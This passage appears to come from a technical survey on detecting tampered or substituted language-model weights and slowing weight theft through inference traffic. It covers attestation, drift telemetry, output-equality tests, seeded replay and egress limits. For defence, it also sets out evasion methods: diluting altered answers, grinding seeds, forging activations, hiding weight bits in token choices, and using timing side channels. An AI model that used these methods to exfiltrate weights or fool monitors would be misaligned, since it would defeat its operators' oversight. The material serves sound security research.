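A changed digest shows that the weights are wrong but not what changed them. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's sensor links each GPU operation to the Python code that requested it. In their demonstration, the malicious edit was ordinary GPU work that opened no file, so a host log of processes and file changes would have looked normal. Since serving never writes to the weights, a write from an unfamiliar library after loading would be strong evidence of compromise, and the trace would identify the package to remove. But Stealthium describes its detection of the weight changes themselves as ongoing research, and tracing can't reveal a Rowhammer flip because no operation writes to the affected weights.

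If re-hashing, test inputs or tracing runs on a machine that the intruder controls, the intruder can save the correct digest or reference numbers and return them whenever the operator asks. The main defense is attestation, in which the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the software can't read. The operator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the digest with the expected one. If the attested software includes the program that hashes the weights, that program's reports become much harder to fake.

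Attestation of the whole path from file to GPU is not yet routine. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the rest of its host, and an extension called TDX Connect is meant to bring the accelerator inside the same boundary. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, already offer hashing on the GPU, but they say hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification depend on TDX Connect. The NVIDIA design described earlier does require attestation before releasing the key to the weights.

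An attested machine can still be compromised. The signature covers what the hardware measured, usually at start-up, so it may not cover a library that the program imports later. A program with a security flaw also passes attestation, and an intruder can exploit the flaw afterwards. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also helps against Rowhammer, because it gives a whole GPU to one protected virtual machine, which prevents another customer from hammering memory next to the victim's.

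An operator without attestation can instead ask for evidence about individual calculations. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the server issues a short cryptographic commitment that prevents it from changing its intermediate results later, and a verifier audits selected layers. This adds less than 1% to the server's work on recent models. An alteration that affects only unaudited layers may go undetected. Methods that prove every operation close this gap but require far more work.

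### Models that change legitimately

A fixed digest can't reveal tampering in a model that keeps learning while it serves users, because every legitimate update changes the digest. If updates arrive in batches, the operator can hash the weights after each approved update and expect no change until the next. For models that update almost continuously, *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. The paper is a single-author preprint about firms that hide updates from the people who validate their models. Its central proof also applies to intruders because it doesn't depend on who changed the weights.

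The operator keeps a fixed reference set of inputs and records the probabilities that the model gives to each possible output. After an update, it compares the old probabilities P with the new ones Q using the *KL divergence*, which is the average log likelihood ratio between them:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs y, and Nagaraj adds up the results for all the reference inputs. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with 90% probability. If an update lowers this to 80%, the divergence is about 0.037. If the update lowers it to 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. An update that leaves the probabilities unchanged gives a divergence of zero, however many weights it altered.

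The software adds up the divergences of successive updates and writes a log entry each time the total grows by a set amount. A hash chain links each version of the weights to the previous version and to the data that produced it, so an edit that did not come from training data should stand out.

An attacker can keep the running total low by splitting a change into many small updates. For small updates, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the step size, so ten equal steps give about a tenth of the total that a single step would. In the example, moving from 90% to 80% one percentage point at a time gives a total of about 0.004 instead of 0.037. Nagaraj acknowledges that the total does not bound the overall change. An operator should therefore also compare the current model directly with the originally approved version.

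Even a direct comparison has a *detection floor* δ, the smallest divergence that the test can distinguish from hardware noise. Nagaraj proves that for any δ above zero, some changes to the weights stay undetectable. The output probabilities vary continuously with the weights, and the divergence is zero when nothing has changed, so every change smaller than some distance r, in any direction, produces a divergence below δ. Better measurement can shrink this region but cannot remove it.

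The proof does not show that changes inside the region can do any harm, and Nagaraj states that it gives no formula for the region's size and no link between that size and the amount of telemetry. The paper also defines ε* inconsistently. The abstract describes it as the radius of a ball of undetectable changes, but the theorem defines it as the largest undetectable change in any direction. For the simple classifier in the paper, that largest change is infinite, because one can shift all of the classifier's output scores by the same amount, however large, without affecting its probabilities. Such a shift is harmless, but it means that ε* can't be used as a limit on how far a model has drifted.

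Nagaraj recommends periodically inspecting the weights directly, in addition to monitoring telemetry. The time between inspections is the amount of drift the operator will tolerate divided by the fastest rate of hidden drift. For example, an operator that tolerates 0.1 units of drift and faces hidden drift of up to 0.01 units a day would inspect every ten days. But the operator can't observe hidden drift, so it has to estimate or assume the rate.

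In practice, the choice of reference inputs is probably a bigger problem than the detection floor. Gan and Ghodsi mention backdoored models, which misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If the reference set doesn't contain the trigger, the divergence can stay near zero even though the model's behaviour on that trigger has changed completely.

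## Testing outputs for a substituted or altered model

An operator can also check the model's output for signs of tampering. If an intruder edits the weights, swaps in another model or adds hidden instructions to every request, the answers follow a different probability distribution from the intended model's, and a large enough sample can reveal the difference. Unlike digests and attestation, which cover only what a machine has loaded, an output test covers everything between the request and the answer, including tampering at the gateway.

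The simplest checks, asking a model to identify itself and testing it on an exam, don't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could name their family and developer but could not reliably give their size or numerical precision, and a hidden instruction often made them give the name of a different model. Compressing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

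### What changes when the suspect is an intruder

Researchers built most output tests for customers who suspect that an API provider charges for an expensive model but serves a cheaper one, often a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The customer typically sees only text and has to send test prompts, which a dishonest provider can recognise and route to the genuine model.

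An operator that suspects an intruder has advantages over that customer. It holds the original weights, knows its own settings, and can record random seeds and the model's internal numbers. It can also test on logged traffic, so the intruder has no special test prompts to recognise.

But the intruder may also be harder to catch than a dishonest provider. A provider saves little money unless the cheaper model answers a large share of requests, whereas an intruder who wants one harmful answer for one customer might alter only a few responses. Experiments on fine-tuned models (models given extra training) and hidden instructions are therefore better evidence about intruders than the more common experiments on quantised copies.

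### Tests that need only the text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service under test. They compare the two samples using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures whether answers resemble others from the same source more than answers from the other source:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

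Here a and a′ are answers from the reference model, b and b′ are answers from the service, E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service 80%, and each answers "no" the rest of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.82, two service answers with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.74. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. For identical models it would be zero, apart from chance variation in the sample.

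With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the MMD test had a median power (detection rate) of 77% against quantised models and models that watermark their text, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected a model fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that an intruder who retrains a model for one purpose will also change its answers to unrelated prompts, which helps the operator detect the change. However, the models in these tests were not trained to hide the change.

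Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services and flagged 11. A flag shows only that the outputs differ, which a new software release or an undisclosed setting can also cause.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model, then scores these and the service's answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens their words fall. The tester then records the share of reference answers that scored lower than the service's answer. If the models are identical, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures the departure from an even spread.

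Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute and averaged their test's power, or probability of detecting the substitute, over all shares from 0 to 100%. Their test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 for three 4-bit copies, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For 8-bit copies of two of the models, their test averaged about 0.05, which is no better than chance at a 5% false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

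Formatting can distort the results of a test that compares text position by position. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged the provider every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the provider only 21% of the time.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a problem that the other two tests mostly leave aside, which is that honest providers run the same model with different settings. One setting is the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Others discourage repetition or add a default instruction. API-TAIL gives each answer a score for how surprising it is to the reference model:

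z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

The surprise sₜ of token t is minus the logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's distribution at that point. The software looks for a single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of unknown settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the highest of their 95th percentiles.

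Mei and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 services they classed as plain and honest, below their limit of 10%. They then simulated audits in which a substitute wrote 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the audits detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

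| Test | Answers from the service | Answers generated locally | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 250 | 250 | Median 0.77 when every answer is altered |
| Rank-based uniformity | 100 | 10,000 | 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies, averaged over all shares of altered answers |
| API-TAIL | 200 | None per audit, after calibration | At least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings with 10% of answers altered |

In the same simulations, MMD and the rank-based test had zero power at 10% substitution. Both were at a disadvantage because their thresholds had to allow for every legitimate configuration at once. An operator that knows its own settings can calibrate against those alone, so either test may have more power in that operator's deployment.

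### Altering only some of the answers

An intruder can make tampering harder to detect by *diluting* it. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a mixture in which a fraction q of answers come from the altered model and the rest from the intended one. Suppose a test averages some score over n answers, and the altered model shifts the score by d standard deviations. With dilution, the average shifts by only q × d, while its random error is about 1/√n. The test works when the shift exceeds the error by some factor c, so it needs

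n = (c / (q × d))²

answers. The number grows as 1/q², so altering 10% of answers instead of all of them makes detection 100 times as expensive. For a shift of half a standard deviation, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%, c is about 2.9. The operator then needs about 34 answers if all are altered, 3,400 if 10% are, and 340,000 if 1% are.

The same rule applies to the MMD. In the yes-or-no example, if only a tenth of the service's answers come from the altered model, the service answers "yes" 89% of the time and the MMD falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of answers from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model and the rest from the original, the MMD test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

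When each altered answer is very unusual, a test on the tail of the distribution can do better than a test on the average. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary answers average 0 while altered ones average 3. If ten of 1,000 answers are altered, one or two ordinary answers and about five altered ones should score above 3. A rule that raises an alarm when at least four answers score above 3 has a false-alarm rate of about 5% and catches the tampering about 93% of the time. A test on the average of the same 1,000 answers catches it only about a quarter of the time and would need about 11,000 answers to do as well. The tail test's advantage shrinks as the fraction of altered answers, q, falls, because ordinary answers then outnumber altered ones even in the tail, and the number of answers needed again grows as 1/q².

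Another reason to use the tail is that the model's settings may be unknown. In this example, altering 10% of answers raises the average by 0.3. A legitimate change of settings could raise it by the same amount, and the average would not distinguish the two causes however many samples were taken. Counting extreme answers can still distinguish them, because tampering shifts a few answers a lot, while the change of settings shifts all of them a little.

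The tail helps little when the altered answers are typical of the intended model. API-TAIL was weakest at detecting the previous release of the model it was checking. With 10% of answers substituted, its power was 0.33 on short answers from one provider, and doubling the requests to 400 raised it to 0.62. On long answers from the developer's own platform, its power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. A lightly edited copy of the operator's own weights could resemble the original even more closely than a previous release does.

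### Replaying requests with the same seed

Distribution tests need many answers because a model can answer the same question in many different ways. An operator that records the random seed can remove nearly all of this variation.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. A common sampling method draws a random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The seed determines the random numbers, so a trusted copy with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should pick the same token.

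In practice the copies sometimes disagree, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of additions in a GPU depends on its type, its software and how many requests it is processing at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large model without random sampling and got 80 different answers.

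Special software can make results exactly repeatable on fixed hardware, which lets the operator check for an exact match. But services that use several kinds of GPU still need a test that tolerates small differences.

*Token-DiFR*, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures how bad each mismatch is. The trusted copy reads the prompt and the complete answer in one pass, which is usually three to five times as fast as generating the answer. At every position it computes the totals and subtracts the total of the token that the service chose from the highest total:

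δ = highest total − total of the chosen token

If both machines produced the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the trusted copy gives "river" a total of 7.31 and "stream" 7.30. If the service returned "stream", δ is 0.01, which rounding could plausibly explain, but a word with a total of 2 would put δ above 5, too large for rounding to be a plausible explanation. The method limits extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with that of known honest runs.

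Over 98% of tokens matched between honest servers and the trusted copy. This is compatible with the frequent mismatches in whole responses mentioned earlier. If each token matches with 98% probability, independently of the others, a 100-token response has an 87% chance of at least one mismatch.

Karvonen and colleagues tested models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the two smaller models, Token-DiFR separated 4-bit copies from honest runs almost perfectly within a few hundred tokens, about the length of one long answer. Detecting compression of only the model's saved intermediate results took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs of the largest model came from different kinds of GPU, the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the service.

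Rare, large deviations matter in replay tests as well. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely candidates. Averaging δ missed the fault for the largest model on mixed hardware, but methods that gave more weight to rare, large values of δ found it. They recommend running several versions of the test side by side.

A shared seed also makes the test harder to cheat. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average surprise matched the original's. A detector based on average surprise then did barely better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained accurate. Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of replay to look for stolen weights hidden in answers.

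An intruder on the inference server can still cheat if that server chooses the seed. For a short answer such as "yes", the intruder can try seeds until one would make the genuine model output "yes" too. The gateway should therefore assign the seed and keep its own record of the answer sent to the user. The trusted copy must also predate the intrusion, since the outputs of two copies with the same alteration will match.

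### Comparing the model's internal numbers

Two outputs can have the same tokens even when the calculations behind them differ slightly. The model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, show those differences directly, but they take up a lot of space.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less, so they agree better between machines. TOPLOC encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of an 8-billion-weight model. A verifier recomputes the activations and accepts the answer if the differences stay below fixed thresholds. According to *INTELLECT-2*, which used TOPLOC to check answers from untrusted machines, verification can be up to 100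 times as fast as generation.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt and numerical precision in their experiments with no false alarms, and that it tolerated different GPUs. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed thresholds miss smaller changes such as quantisation, so it doesn't detect every change of precision.

*Activation-DiFR*, from the same paper as Token-DiFR, multiplies the activations from both machines by the same random matrix. This compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The verifier then measures the distance between the two compressed sets. The method detected 4-bit copies almost perfectly from two tokens, and it needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

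Activations cannot prove that the model wrote the text. An intruder can write any answer, run it through the genuine model as if the model had produced it, and submit the resulting activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider would gain nothing from this, because running the genuine model costs as much as serving it honestly, but an intruder is using the victim's hardware and isn't trying to save money. An operator should therefore combine activation checks with seeded replay, which tests whether the model would have chosen those words.

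### Changes that act only on rare inputs

Like the fixed reference set described earlier, black-box tests miss a backdoor if none of the test prompts contain its secret phrase, however many answers they collect. Retraining the weights may change other answers too, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but an intruder at the gateway can leave the weights alone and redirect only the requests that contain the phrase. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against an attacker who knows how it works.

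Replaying real traffic is better, because the secret phrase must appear in a request to have any effect. But operators usually replay only a random sample. If they replay 1% of requests and the intruder uses the phrase in five, the chance of replaying at least one of those five is about 5%.

An operator could replay every request, using perhaps a fifth to a third of the computation needed to generate the answers if checking is three to five times as fast. But it would have to judge each answer separately instead of averaging over thousands, which raises the base-rate problem. If one answer in a million is altered and the test wrongly flags one unaltered answer in 10,000, the operator gets about 100 false alarms for each altered answer. A harmful answer that differs completely from what the trusted copy would write should stand out from most of these false alarms. An answer that differs in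 a single word, such as "approve" instead of "reject", may not stand out if the genuine model gave the two words nearly equal probability.

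## Detecting weights that leave through ordinary traffic

An intruder who alters one answer in a million may go unnoticed, but one who smuggles the weights out inside answers needs a great many of them. The time a theft takes is

T = M / (E × f)

where M is the size of the weights, E is the amount of data that leaves each day, and f is the fraction of it that the thief can use. At 1 GB a day, a terabyte of weights takes 1,000 days. An operator can lengthen the theft by reducing E or f, which gives its other detectors more time to work.

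### Limits on outgoing data

An *egress limit* caps E. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits, introduced with Claude Opus 4, on the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and experimental, and didn't give the figures an outsider would need to work out how long a theft would take. The security standard they support also excludes state attackers who single out the company. Anthropic reports that setting the limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which is useful whatever the size of the limits.

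Inference servers are the difficult case because they have to send answers to customers. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a developer's best model might generate so little text over its lifetime that a limit on uploads could rule out theft. Under a common rule for allocating training compute, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. If it then generated vastly more text than that, the developer would have done better to train a stronger model. Greenblatt therefore expected the model's lifetime output to exceed the size of its weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and perhaps not at all.

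The rest of the proposal describes how to shrink that output. An inner data centre holds the strong model, and an outer one handles traffic with users. Both hold a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. The inner centre uses the weak model's predictions to compress each answer, and the outer centre uses the same predictions to decompress it. A token to which the weak model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1 bits and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10.

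Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At two bytes per token, the books would take up 16 times as much space as the weights. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up a tenth of the space the weights do, so even a thief who controlled every outgoing bit could not finish stealing the weights. In a small experiment with the Pythia family of models, compression got below one bit per token. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 but thought it unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to be more predictable.

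The volume of traffic has also become a problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1 TB model behind servers that send out 1,000 GB a day. At four bytes of text per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day. Compressed to one bit each, they come to 31 GB, enough to carry the weights out in 32 days. At 0.1 bits per token, the theft would take 320 days.

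Greenblatt, who disclaimed expertise in security, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. The main attraction of upload limits is that counting bytes on a cable is simple. An operator can attach several independent monitors, or use a cable that can't carry more than the limit, and both methods work even if the servers are compromised. A limit does not stop an intruder from running the model on servers they have taken over.

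### Text that looks natural

The simplest way to send weights out through ordinary traffic is to encode them as strings of arbitrary tokens. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposes running all outgoing data through a small language model and flagging or blocking any data to which the model assigns a low probability. The filter measures *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If the small model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would score about 100,000 or more.

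Such a filter can work even with many false alarms. Karvonen calculates that if an operator let 100 MB of flagged text through every day, a thief would need 20,000 days to move 2 TB that way.

A thief can also hide weights in sensible text. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a server that picks the most likely next token to send a 0 and the second most likely to send a 1. The text reads naturally and carries one bit per token, enough to move a terabyte in 32 days at 250 billion tokens a day. In the discussion under Karvonen's post, a critic argued that compressing the output is strictly better than filtering it. Both methods rely on the text being predictable, but compression also sets a hard limit on the number of bits sent. Someone replied that the filter is useful against intruders who control only some of the machines, and that an operator can use both methods.

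*Steganography* means hiding data in innocent-looking messages. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem on the limits of testing the text alone. If basic cryptography works, then for every efficient test there is a way to hide messages in text that the test flags hardly more often than honest text. The theorem's hiding method may be too slow to use, but the result suggests that an operator should also use information beyond the text. The random seed is the obvious candidate, because it leaves an honest server with very little choice of words.

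### The theft as a game

Rinberg and colleagues define the problem as a game between a thief and a *warden*, the program that checks outgoing answers.

1. The thief's program on the inference server and an accomplice outside agree on a code.
2. The game draws n random bits, which stand for the weights, and a random seed.
3. The server sees both and writes an answer of at most ℓ tokens.
4. The warden checks the answer against the seed. If it raises an alarm, the thief loses.
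5. Otherwise the accomplice tries to reconstruct the n bits from the answer, and the thief wins if all of them are right.

A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no thief's chance of winning exceeds that of a blind guess by more than ε. The accomplice knows the seed in the main version of the game but not in a second, harder version.

The game favors the thief, who may know the model's exact probabilities both inside and outside the provider's systems. Rinberg and colleagues defend this assumption with a plausible case in which a thief who has already stolen a small model uses that model's public service as the channel for stealing a larger one.

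In a real deployment, the API server logs every request, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions. An isolated *verification server* replays a random sample of requests with the logged seeds, and the security team examines large discrepancies between the replayed and logged answers.

### How a score limits the hidden bits

The warden scores each token by the probability that an honest server with this seed would have produced it, given the usual rounding differences between machines. Rinberg and colleagues call this probability the *fixed-seed sampling likelihood*.

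Some software picks each token by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1, after giving each token a stretch of that line as long as its probability. Suppose "river" covers 0 to 0.60, "stream" 0.60 to 0.90 and "lake" the rest, and the seed gives u = 0.599. An honest server should write "river", but a small rounding difference could move the boundary and produce "stream". The warden therefore centers a narrow bell curve on u and measures how much of it falls in each stretch. With a standard deviation of 0.001, "river" scores 84%, "stream" 16% and "lake" practically zero. If the seed had given 0.3, only "river" would have been plausible. For the Gumbel method, the warden instead estimates how likely rounding errors are to give the server's token the highest score.

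The warden flags any token whose probability is below a threshold τ. To avoid a flag, the thief must choose from the set A of tokens with probability at least τ, and that choice conveys at most log₂ |A| bits. The thief can send nothing if only "river" is acceptable, and one bit if "stream" is acceptable too. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/τ tokens can reach the threshold, so a threshold of one in eight allows at most eight tokens, or three bits. The sum of log₂ |A| over all positions is an upper limit on the number of bits an answer can hide without a flag, whatever code the thief uses.

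The paper's main theorem gives the same limit for whole answers. Its bound on the false-alarm rate exceeds 100% at any threshold strict enough to restrict the thief, so the evidence for a low rate has to come from experiments.

Two further theorems cover an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, about 98% of positions allowed only one token. If the remaining positions allow two, one theorem caps a thief with limited computing time at about 0.02 bits per token. The other theorem assumes a stricter rule, that the server must commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next. Its printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same figures, which is odd because a stricter rule shouldn't loosen the limit. The formula appears to count every forced token as wrong for the thief, although half of them would match the desired bit by chance. Correcting for this gives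 about 0.0003 bits.

### From one day to 200

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, the larger of which (Qwen3-30B) has 30 billion. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chat logs, using up to 500 tokens per answer.

The score gave about 0.1% of honest Qwen3-30B tokens the worst possible rating, so the researchers added a second check, the token's rank in the model's raw scores before any randomness is applied. In their main results, they divide tokens below the threshold into two groups. A token in the top eight counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits. One outside the top eight counts as "dangerous" and can carry as much as the whole vocabulary allows, up to about 16 bits.

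For Qwen3-30B, the combined test left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example of 1 TB of weights and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, a thief limited to 0.5% of the traffic could take 5 GB a day and would need 200 days instead of one.

The paper writes the daily traffic as "1000Gb", but its figures of one day for the theft without the test and 200 days with it only work if that means gigabytes. If it meant gigabits, as "Gb" normally does, the traffic would be 125 GB a day, and the theft would take eight days without the test and 1,600 with it.

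A second, more important inconsistency is in the false-alarm rate, which the abstract gives as below 10⁻², or 1%, and the list of contributions gives as 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. If false alarms are independent, a 1% rate would mean at least one flagged token in 99% of honest 500-token answers, compared with 5% of answers at one in 10,000. The lower figure is probably intended, since the paper's charts show the rate in per cent. But it would rest on only about 25 flagged tokens, because the test produced at most 250,000 tokens.

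The 200-fold slowdown is also measured against a thief who uses each token's full 16-bit capacity, which produces gibberish that a perplexity filter would catch. The slowdown leaves the thief half a per cent of that capacity, or 0.08 bits per token, which is about 12 times slower than hiding one bit in each token of natural text. The example also treats every byte of text as usable. At four bytes per token, the choice of tokens can carry only about half that many bits, so the one-day and 200-day estimates should both roughly double.

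The 0.5% figure is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to achieve much less. But they measured it on ordinary conversations, and concede that a thief might find prompts or settings that leave more tokens acceptable. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. This can further increase the number of acceptable tokens.

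Whether 200 days is long enough to catch the theft depends on the operator's other detectors. If they have a 5% chance of detecting it each day, a 200-day theft goes undetected about once in 28,000 attempts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes a chance of only 0.1% a day for a careful attacker, and at that rate the same theft goes undetected 82% of the time. A thief can also shorten all of these times by compressing the weights before sending them.

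### Accounts, images and video

The example of 1,000 GB a day assumes the accomplice can read every customer's answers. *Aggressive Compression* assumes instead that the thief opens fake accounts and receives only the answers sent to them. It allows up to 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and lets the thief use a tenth of the data in each answer. The table applies those assumptions to an uncompressed 3.6 TB model with 1.8 trillion weights.

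| What each account receives daily | Data per account | Time to copy 3.6 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 6 days |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 4 hours |

Text may therefore be less of a concern for an operator than other kinds of output. Rinberg and colleagues' replay test covers only text, and Karvonen also expected images and audio to be harder to filter. *Aggressive Compression* suggests keeping the language model's servers physically apart from the systems that assemble images, sound and video, so that the servers that hold the valuable weights need to send out only text.

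### What the limit takes for granted

The theorems assume that the thief has no *side channel*, a way to send information other than through the content of the answers. The most obvious side channel is timing. If answers appear token by token and the server can delay each token by one of two recognisable amounts, 250 billion tokens carry 31 GB a day, at least six times what the text test allows. Network delays would blur the signal, but the margin is large. If the server releases each answer whole, it can use only one delay per answer, which at 2 KB per answer comes to 500 million bits, or about 62 MB, a day. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

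A thief may not need to send the weights through the inference server. In one of the paper's examples, an intruder copies an encrypted backup from a less guarded system and then needs only the key. Even at 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 3,200 tokens. Egress limits and replay tests protect only large secrets, so the keys need separate protection.

Verification works only if the verification server is not compromised, but an intruder who took over the inference servers may be able to take over this one too. It is easier to defend in some ways, because it can run simple, slow code that rarely changes and can be almost entirely cut off from the network. An operator could also run several verification servers, each with its own staff. Because the server needs a copy of the weights, it is also a target for theft. However, its egress limit can be far lower than that of the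 inference servers, because it only has to send out its verification results.

The logs must contain every answer exactly as sent. Digests can't reveal missing or false entries, so the gateway that forwards the answers should write the log. Rinberg and colleagues add a rule that no message may leave without a matching request. An operator could also compare the volume of logged answers with the bytes counted by a network switch.

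The attacker must not know which answers the verification server will check, or they can hide the weights in the others. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, since the server can choose its sample after the answers are logged. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

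Going slowly doesn't help the thief much. A terabyte fills 500 million answers of 2 KB, whether they leave in a day or a year, so checking one answer in 10 million should catch about 50. The thief could hide less in each answer, but at one dangerous token per answer would need 500 billion answers, which is 1,000 days of the entire traffic. Every answer would then contain a flagged token, compared with about 5% of normal answers. To notice this, the operator has to combine scores across answers, and the right way to group them could be by user, by machine or by position in the answer. Rinberg and colleagues leave that choice to the operator.

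The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its threat model allows outside users to choose them, but an appendix requires that no adversary can choose or influence them. The appendix's rule is better because letting users choose seeds freely defeats seeded replay, as explained earlier.

### Spoiling or tracing a stolen copy

If a theft takes months, the operator can try to make pieces stolen at different times incompatible. Many rearrangements of a model's weights, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, leave its answers unchanged. Greenblatt suggests applying a new rearrangement at regular intervals. *Aggressive Compression* tested a related scheme that rotates parts of the weights, and found that a thief can undo much of it with standard matrix algebra. Recovering a working layer took only tens of training steps, though relearning a whole model this way seemed much harder.

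The paper's most promising defence was a *forensic watermark*, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that identifies a particular copy. The watermark encodes a 128-bit message, giving the time and the server or data centre of origin, across randomly chosen weights in one layer. An error-correcting code makes the message recoverable even if some bits are damaged. Adding the watermark took 0.1 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU, once the weights and data were loaded. The full message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens.

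A watermark can help an operator identify a theft only after it has happened. If a suspicious model turns up elsewhere and the operator can examine its weights, finding the message in them would be very strong evidence of theft and would show which server to investigate. Watermarking also changes the digest of the weights, so an operator that marks each server's copy differently needs a separate signed digest for each copy. The researchers did not test whether a thief who knows about the watermark can remove it.

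## Estimating the hidden state with a hidden Markov model

If a theft takes 200 days, each detector produces 4,800 hourly readings, and perhaps none of them is convincing alone. Bayes' rule can combine them, but in the earlier examples a server was either safe or compromised for the whole period. In practice, a server can be safe on Monday and compromised on Tuesday, so Monday's normal logs are only weak evidence about Tuesday. A *hidden Markov model* lets the hidden state change between readings.

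### Predicting and reweighting

The model consists of a starting belief and two sets of probabilities. A *transition probability* is the chance that a system in one state will be in another one time step later. An *emission distribution* gives the probability of each observation in a given state. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and each observation only on the state at that moment.

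The operator updates its belief in two steps, which together are called a *filter*. Let b be the belief that the server was compromised an hour ago, and p the probability that a safe server becomes compromised within an hour. If a compromised server stays compromised, the first step predicts the present belief b′ before looking at any new data:

b′ = b + (1 − b) × p

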